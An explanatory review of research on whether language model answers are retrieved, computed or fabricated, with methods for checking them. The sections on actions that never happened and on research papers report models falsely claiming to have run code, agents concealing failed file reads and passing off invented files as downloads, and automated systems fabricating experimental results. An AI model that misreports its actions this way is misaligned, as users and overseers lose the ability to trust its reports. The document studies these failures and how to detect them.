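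Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test of whether a model can tell if it is retrieving an answer from its parameters or taking it from its context. In the original experiment, each prompt contradicted a fact that the model had stored, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. Each case belonged to one of three groups, depending on how strongly the model's hidden states favoured the stored or the supplied answer, and the model had to predict which group. Llama 3 70B was right in 46 percent of cases for one measure and 54 percent for the other. A simple classifier that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50 and 55 percent. The model's predictions are therefore not evidence that it can tell the two sources apart.

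Results on injections vary widely with the set-up. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight models with up to 15 billion parameters whether their computation had changed. Their answers separated real changes from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.5007, which is close to chance. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences they had altered internally. It was right 89.6 percent of the time, against 11.1 percent by chance. When they made a change of the same relative strength at layer 6 instead of layer 0, its accuracy fell to 37.7 percent.

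In both studies, a probe could read the information from the hidden states. In Rubin and colleagues' trials, it identified the altered sentence 99.1 percent of the time, and it did better than chance even in a network with random parameters. A strong injection evidently leaves an obvious trace, so a model doesn't need a general ability to inspect its own computation to find it. In Ferrara's study, probes detected the changes with 75 and 95.8 percent accuracy in the two models where the strength had been calibrated, but the models' answers didn't reflect this information.

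Training can improve such reports. Ferrara's comparison model, which had been fine-tuned to report these changes, detected them almost perfectly. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what features inside Llama 3.1 8B respond to. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 and Qwen3 8B scored 70. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64 or 74, depending on how the researchers connected the two networks. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier version, scored 77, so the advantage seems to come from having a similar network rather than from being the same model.

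An explanation is also useful if it predicts what the model will do when the question changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misread a line of code because of its variable names. The line adds a number called "min" to a random number below "max", and the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the numbers "a" and "b", it gave the wrong range in only one of 30.

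Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their behaviour. The models improved on cases that were not part of the training, including questions with planted hints. Training them to explain their behaviour in free text had mixed results. Three tools that describe a network's hidden states did not help another model make these predictions. The researchers don't attribute the improvement to introspection, because a model could learn which edits usually matter without examining its own states.

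### Actions that never happened

A model can also misreport actions outside its own network, such as running code. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In more than 1,000 conversations, the model had no tool for running code but repeatedly said it had run some. In 71 transcripts it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. Transluce was looking for such claims, so these numbers don't indicate how common the claims were in everyday use.

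Transluce proposed several causes. Rewarding correct final answers may encourage a model to guess or to imitate using a tool. A model that has learned to solve problems with tools may also continue as if it had them when they are missing. Another proposed cause is that the model's written reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in its context, so when a user asked how it had obtained a number, it could only make up a plausible explanation.

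Developers now test for related behaviour before releasing models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes automated audits that include a score for unfaithful reasoning. The audits still consistently find such reasoning, though internal evaluations show improvement in more powerful models. This score doesn't show how often a model falsely claims to have used a tool.

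Agents have more opportunities to misreport how they got an answer, because they carry out long tasks and the user often reads only the final report. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with deliberate obstacles, such as a broken file-reading tool. The instructions did not encourage the agents to lie. The table gives the share of tasks in which a model concealed the problem in the way described.

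| Obstacle | What the agent did | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file won't open | Answered without disclosing this | 27.5% | 62.5% | 97.5% |
| The file lacks the information | Answered without disclosing this | 55% | 76% | 90% |
| The file won't open, but a similar one will | Used the other file without saying so | 2.5% | 54% | 90% |
| There is no download tool | Created the file and passed it off as real | 5% | 22% | 42.5% |
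| The file to download doesn't exist | Created the file and passed it off as real | 0% | 45% | 70% |

The files the agents created included medical records and policy reports. Some agents saved such a file under the name the user had requested, then read and analysed it as if they had downloaded it. At that point the agent is retrieving information from its context, but it made up that information itself.

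The zero in the last row belongs to GPT-5. It often created a file but labelled it as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues counted as honest. They point out that OpenAI describes measures against deception in GPT-5's system card, the report published with the model. But when the download tool was missing, GPT-5 still left this out of its report in 72.5 percent of tasks. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 also served as the judge.

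### Checking a paper against its code

Automated research systems write code, run experiments and describe the results in a paper. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked 144 such papers against their code. Their method, FabScore, uses an AI coding agent to list each number in a paper's tables and results sections, and each figure label, as a separate claim. The agent then compares each claim with the code and any stored logs. If these aren't enough to judge a claim, it runs the experiment.

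The agent calls a claim verified if the evidence supports it. It reports data fabrication if the code uses different data from the paper, experiment fabrication if the code doesn't carry out the procedure described, and result fabrication if the code produced different numbers. If more than one applies, it reports the one from the earliest stage of the experiment. It has two other verdicts, one for claims with no relevant code and one for claims with too little evidence.

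Of 6,978 claims, the agent verified 50 percent, could not check 28.8 percent and classed 21.2 percent as fabricated. The fabricated claims were about 30 percent of those it could check. Experiment fabrication was by far the most common kind, at 16.8 percent of all claims.

Six researchers reviewed the 144 claims that the agent, Claude Code, had flagged in 30 of the papers, and confirmed 142. They did not search for fabrications it had missed, and there may be many. A second agent, Codex, raised more false alarms on the same papers, but the reviewers confirmed 270 of its findings. Unless Codex just divided the results into more claims, Claude Code missed many fabrications, and the true rate is higher than 21.2 percent.

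FabScore's definition of fabrication is broader than the one used here. In roughly 540 of its 1,479 fabricated claims, a program did compute the number, but not in the way the paper describes, because of a wrong formula, steps in the wrong order or a bug. Around 590 claims, or 8 percent of all those examined, are fabrications in the strict sense, because they rest on made-up data or on values that someone wrote into the code or simulated in place of a measurement. A language model sorted the claims by cause, so the figures are approximate.

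The rates also vary widely between systems. The share of fabricated claims was 53.6 percent for MLR-Agent, a system from 2025, and 0.4 percent for FARS, a system from 2026 that probably uses stronger models and divides the work among several agents. At a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author, 59.3 percent of the accepted papers in the study contained at least one fabricated claim. People also contributed to those papers, so the AI may not be responsible for every fabrication. The conference's AI reviewers, who mostly looked for contradictions within the text, raised concerns about only 13.8 percent of the fabricated claims.

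### What an execution log can prove

An execution log is a record of the commands that a system ran and what they returned. The software that runs the commands writes the log, not the model, so a reader can use it to tell a computed result from an invented one. In 85.9 percent of result fabrications, the number in the paper contradicted a stored log or results file. In a paper by FARS, for instance, the results file recorded a difference of 2.2 percentage points, but the paper reported about 10.

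Checking a reported result requires reading the code, even when the log matches the result. One conference paper reported a success rate of 85.5 percent, supposedly the share of attempts in which a system reached its goal. The code contained a fixed rate of 0.85 and added random noise to it. Running this program produces a genuine log, but the program never measures the success rate.

| What the log and the code contain | What follows for the reported number |
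|---|---|
| No run at all | The claim to have run something is false |
| A run that ended in an error | The number has some other origin |
| A run with a different result | The number doesn't come from this run |
| A matching result from a value fixed in the code | The program ran, but it measured nothing |
| A matching result from code that does what the paper describes | The number was computed |

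The first row covers whether the model took the action it claimed, not how it got the number. If a model claims to have used a calculator for 36 + 59 and answers 95, the log can show that it didn't, but the model may still have computed the sum inside the network. The log must also come from outside the model, because a model can write text that looks just like a program's output even when no program ran.

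### Lies, errors or imitation?

Guo and colleagues call the behaviour of their agents deception, which they define by judging the same task twice:

Φ(report, goal) > Φ(log, goal)

The function Φ is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, so the inequality holds whenever the report indicates success and the log indicates failure, whatever the reason. The model may be lying, meaning that it represents the failure internally and writes the false report to hide it. It may have made an error by losing or misreading the information about the failure. Or it may be imitating, meaning that it writes what usually comes next in a report of this kind. Claude's "carried the 1" looks like imitation, because there was no failure to hide.

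Many of the agents' reports are hard to explain by ignorance. Their logs contain lines such as "Dose found: None", followed by a specific dose. When Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess and to report any problems, the share of concealed failures fell from 64–83 percent to 25–50 percent. The instruction could hardly have had this effect if the models had no usable information about the failures.

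Strict answer formats cause part of the problem. Many tasks required one, such as a single option from a list, and concealment fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points when the researchers dropped this requirement. Karvonen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model invented a file name for a tool call after the system prompt told it to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. A model that discloses a problem once the format allows it was probably not trying to hide it.

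This doesn't explain why some agents created whole documents. Removing hints about a document's content from the instructions made little difference, and when the download was the agents' only task, they created false files at least as often. Guo and colleagues suspect that training rewards answers that look complete, and that agents treat an error message as a minor obstacle. Either would lead agents to produce false reports without intending to deceive.

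For research papers, the direction of the mistakes would help distinguish copying errors from lies or imitation. Copying errors should make results look worse about as often as better. Lies should mostly make them look better, and so should imitation, because published papers tend to report successes. The change from 2.2 to 10 points fits lies or imitation, but it is a single example, and Chen and colleagues sort the 206 result fabrications by cause rather than direction.

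To separate lies from imitation, researchers could tell the agent in some trials that the user will read the full log. Concealment would then be pointless and should become rarer, while imitation should continue much as before. If researchers have access to the network, they could also look for features that represent concealment and suppress them while the agent writes its report. If the agent then disclosed the failure, but did not when unrelated features were suppressed, that would be good evidence of a lie.

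## How can someone checking a single answer tell which of the three it is?

Someone who has only a chatbot's finished answer can often establish whether a statement is true by using a search engine, a calculator or a library catalogue, or by asking the chatbot again. Finding out whether the statement was retrieved, computed or fabricated is harder, because they usually can't see an execution log or the model's hidden states, and most of the evidence they do have is indirect.

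### Checking one claim at a time

Suppose a colleague has to check the school librarian's newsletter paragraph before it goes to print. It contains Bacon's line "Reading maketh a full man", the 25 percent rise in loans, and a citation of a journal article for the claim that pupils who borrow more books read better.

Someone checking an answer should first split it into separate claims, because it can mix accurate and invented statements. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* that while he was working on the paper, his assistant, Claude Fable 5, gave him accurate tables from the result files together with three unfounded statements about the study's design, all in the same tone. He noticed only because the statements didn't fit together.

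To check the quotation, the colleague searches for the exact words and looks for the original text, since quotation websites often copy wrong attributions from one another. The words are in Bacon's essay "Of Studies", so the quotation is genuine. Five matching words would normally be weak evidence of copying, but the old-fashioned "maketh" and the correct author make a coincidence unlikely. The model therefore almost certainly retrieved the line, though the colleague can't tell from the search whether it came from the parameters or from a web page in the context.

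The colleague can easily check the percentage, since (300 − 240) ÷ 240 = 25 percent, but should also compare both loan figures with the library's records, because correct arithmetic on wrong figures still gives a wrong result. A correct percentage is little evidence of how the model produced it. To learn more, the colleague can open a new chat and ask for the percentage increase from 263 to 341, which is 29.7 percent. If the model gets several unusual pairs like this right, it can do this kind of calculation and probably calculated the 25 percent too. A wrong answer of "20 percent" would suggest that the model divided the increase by 300 instead of 240, whereas no obvious mistake leads to "37 percent".

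To check the citation, the colleague has to find the article and read the relevant passage. Finding the title in a catalogue is not enough, because many of the real sources that models cited in the HalluHard test did not support the claims. Sánchez similarly distinguishes a citation, which the model only asserts, from a "receipt", which another person can follow to the evidence and check.

| Result of the check | Truth | Likely origin |
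|---|---|---|
| The wording is in Bacon's essay | The quotation is genuine | Retrieval |
| The wording is nowhere to be found | Unconfirmed | Fabrication or faulty recall |
| The recalculated percentage agrees | Correct if both loan figures are | Unclear without further tests |
| No catalogue lists the article | The reference is very probably false | Usually fabrication, sometimes a false reference copied from another text |
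| The article exists but doesn't support the claim | Unsupported, but possibly true | Unclear: the model may have misread the article or attached it to a claim from elsewhere |
| The article supports the claim | As reliable as the article | Retrieval of the reference, and probably of the claim |

### Asking the same question ten times

If a model has no basis for an answer, it may give a different one each time it is asked. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to develop a measure, semantic entropy, for detecting confabulations. The paper uses that word for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick tokens.

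The method collects several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. The simplest version then calculates

semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) × ln p(C)

where p(C) is the share of answers in group C. This version needs only the text of the answers, and it worked about as well as the one that uses the model's probabilities.

One of their questions asks for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug that acts on a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. A model sometimes gave this answer and sometimes a different mutant, KRAS G12D. Suppose that six of ten answers name G12C, three name G12D and one names an unrelated protein, EGFR. The semantic entropy is

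−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed in meaning and 2.30 if all ten differed. The answers need to be grouped by meaning because an entropy based on exact wording would be 2.30 if all ten were worded differently, even if they all named G12C.

The score applies to the question, not to any particular answer. In this example the most common answer is right, but someone who asked only once would have a 40 percent chance of getting a wrong one.

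A person can do the same by hand if the question has only one right answer. If the colleague asks for an article showing that keen borrowers read better, different answers would prove nothing, because many articles might show that. The colleague should instead ask in which journal and year the two researchers published the article with this title. Web search should be off, or the answers may agree only because they come from the same page. Disagreement still doesn't prove fabrication, since a model that calculates its answer can make different mistakes on different attempts.

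Each attempt also needs a new chat. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied long answers from four small Qwen3 models and found that semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. One likely reason is that the first invention, already in the context, makes similar ones more predictable.

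For long texts, Farquhar and colleagues automated the procedure. A program splits the text into claims and, for each claim, writes questions that the claim would answer. The model then answers each question three more times. They tested this method on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, and the method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

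### How well does repeated sampling work?

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy based on wording. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from their Oxford research group, OATML, estimates that semantic entropy takes about ten times as much computation as a plain answer.

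More recent evaluations are less favourable. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 data sets, with five samples per question. On question answering, semantic entropy averaged only 0.59 to 0.66 across the four models in the main comparison. A version of SelfCheckGPT that checks whether the other samples support or contradict the original answer did somewhat better, at 0.63 to 0.74.

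The results were worse still for a stronger commercial model. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on seven data sets, mostly with ten samples per question, and semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62. For 39 to 99 percent of the questions with hallucinated answers, depending on the data set, all the samples fell into a single group, which makes the entropy zero.

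Some of this failure comes from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers and grouped answers with similar lists, which can put two different amounts of money in the same group. On their financial summaries, a measure that used the degree of similarity instead of fixed groups scored 0.750, compared with 0.492 for standard semantic entropy, so the samples did differ in ways the grouping missed. A careful person comparing ten short answers would probably notice a changed figure. Farquhar and colleagues' program made the opposite mistake when it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about a launch date.

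Detectors can also combine several signals. *BEACON* (2026) adds tests such as whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded, and reports an AUROC of 0.81, about 0.23 more than semantic entropy alone. But its AUROC was only 0.54 on yes-or-no questions. With only two possible answers, a model's guesses will often match.

### When the model is consistently wrong

The main weakness of repeated sampling is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. If it has stored the misconception that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, ten new chats may all confidently repeat it. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from their definition of confabulation and acknowledge that the method doesn't detect them.

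Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 additional answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is about chance or worse. It can do worse than chance because self-consistent errors don't vary, while some correct answers do and so look less certain.

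Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many, or slightly more, that stayed the same. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of their errors. This may help explain the low scores for GPT-5.4, although Pawar and colleagues' grouping method also contributed.

Consistency is some evidence of where an answer came from. If ten answers agree, the model is less likely to be guessing at random and more likely to be recalling something, calculating or following a stable shortcut from a name. This fits with what Cheang and colleagues found, that errors based on strong associations look like recall inside the network. But it isn't a strict rule. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models also make some errors with high certainty on questions they can answer correctly, and repeat the same errors in different settings.

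Asking a different model can help. Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer as Qwen2.5 14B on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen's own wrong answer was consistent. The best choice is probably a larger model from another developer, because such a model helped most when Tan and colleagues used hidden states from a second model to detect errors.

Agreement between models is still weaker evidence than it seems. Sánchez gave models from six developers 41 questions about a large collection of financial documents, and they tended to fail on the same ones. Under the original scoring, 47 percent of the questions that at least one model got wrong were missed by most of the models. Under a provisional corrected scoring, the figure was 14 percent. The size of the overlap is uncertain, but the errors were not independent under either scoring. Models trained on similar web pages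 can also share a misconception.

### Asking the model how sure it is

A quicker test is to ask the model for the probability that its answer is right. The usual measure of such estimates is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. Che and colleagues use the same squared gap in their training reward. A wrong answer given with 90 percent confidence has a squared gap of 0.81 (0.9²), while one given with 30 percent confidence has a squared gap of 0.09.

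Some models do this well. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without special access, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Guessing at random and always stating 25 percent confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367.

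The same stated confidence can correspond to different accuracy in different models. When Sánchez supplied only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged 98.5 percent, but its answers were right 82.9 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5's most confident answers had an average stated confidence of 94.5 percent and were right 94.8 percent of the time. These accuracy figures may be slightly too low, because his automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their format.

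On very hard problems, a model's estimates of its own success can be far too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving. For the 87 valid ones, its average estimate was 61.7 percent, but it resolved only nine, or 10.3 percent. The estimates were still useful for ranking, since the model resolved four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75 percent or more and five of the other 70. The model made these estimates before attempting the problems, and forecasting success may be harder than judging a finished answer.

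A model's stated confidence can fail even to rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the stated confidence of five out of six leading models was either unrelated to whether their judgements were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong.

A model's stated confidence can also depend on whose answer it is asked to judge. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, once as the model's own and once as the user's. When asked for a percentage, the models were on average 18 points more confident in answers presented as their own. Their confidence in the user's answers was also better calibrated. Someone checking an answer can therefore open a new chat, present the answer as their own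 and ask how likely it is to be right.

Contradicting the model is a poor way to check its answer. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 was generally more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but it was extremely susceptible to explicit contradiction. If a model backs down when told it is wrong, the cause may be the pressure more than low confidence in the answer.

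A model's stated confidence is even weaker evidence of an answer's origin than of its truth. A model can express high confidence whether it has recalled the answer, calculated it or repeated a firmly stored misconception, and any percentage it gives is itself generated text. In Li and colleagues' comparison, stated confidence was generally a weaker signal of error than disagreement between samples.

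### Choosing a check

| Method | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for the exact words | A distinctive phrase and a search engine | Invented or altered quotations | Texts that aren't online; misattributions that many sites repeat |
| Recalculating | The original figures and the right formula | Arithmetic errors and invented results | Wrong original figures; how the model got the result |
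| Asking again with new numbers | A few new chats | Answers remembered from one version of a problem | Whether the model calculated the original answer |
| Opening the source | The full text and time to read it | Non-existent sources and unsupported claims | Errors in the source itself |
| Asking ten times | Ten new chats and a question with one right answer | Arbitrary guesses | Consistent errors |
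| Asking another model | A model from a different developer | Errors peculiar to one model | Shared misconceptions |
| Asking for a confidence estimate | One more question | Errors about which the model expresses doubt | Confident errors |

Probes and execution logs can add evidence, but someone checking a single answer rarely has access to either. The first, second and fourth methods in the table are the most reliable for deciding whether a claim is true, because they compare the claim with something outside the model. The others are most useful for deciding which claims to check first, or for learning something about an answer's origin.

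### Why most warnings can be false alarms

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when fabrication is rare. Suppose that 5 percent of claims are fabricated, and that a detector flags 90 percent of the fabricated claims (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90 percent of the rest (its specificity). For 1,000 claims, the result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 45 | 5 | 50 |
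| Not fabricated | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged claims, or about 32 percent, are fabricated. In general, if b is the share of all claims that are fabricated,

share of flagged claims that are fabricated = (b × sensitivity) ÷ (b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity))

With the same detector, the share of warnings that are correct is 8 percent if one claim in a hundred is fabricated and 79 percent if 30 in a hundred are. A warning about an obscure article's page numbers therefore deserves more weight than one about a capital city, because models fabricate page numbers more often. A detector's AUROC doesn't reflect this difference, because it doesn't depend on how common fabrication is.

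The detectors described above are also weaker than this imaginary one. A detector with an AUROC of 0.79 catches only about 44 percent of fabricated claims if it wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, assuming the scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width. If 5 percent of all claims are fabricated, about 19 percent of the claims it flags would be fabricated.

If a second detector were as accurate as the imaginary one and its errors were independent, it would flag about 41 of the 45 fabricated claims the first one caught but only about 10 of the 95 false alarms. About 81 percent of the claims flagged by both would then be fabricated. But repeated sampling and stated confidence can both miss the same false claim if the model repeats it consistently and with high confidence, so combining them will usually help less than this.

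Opening the source is a better second step. In the example with 1,000 claims, someone who checks only the 140 flagged ones avoids 86 percent of the work and can still find 45 of the 50 fabrications. The other five are among the 860 claims that the detector didn't flag. Missing them may be acceptable in notes for private use, but a lawyer about to file citations in court has to open every source.
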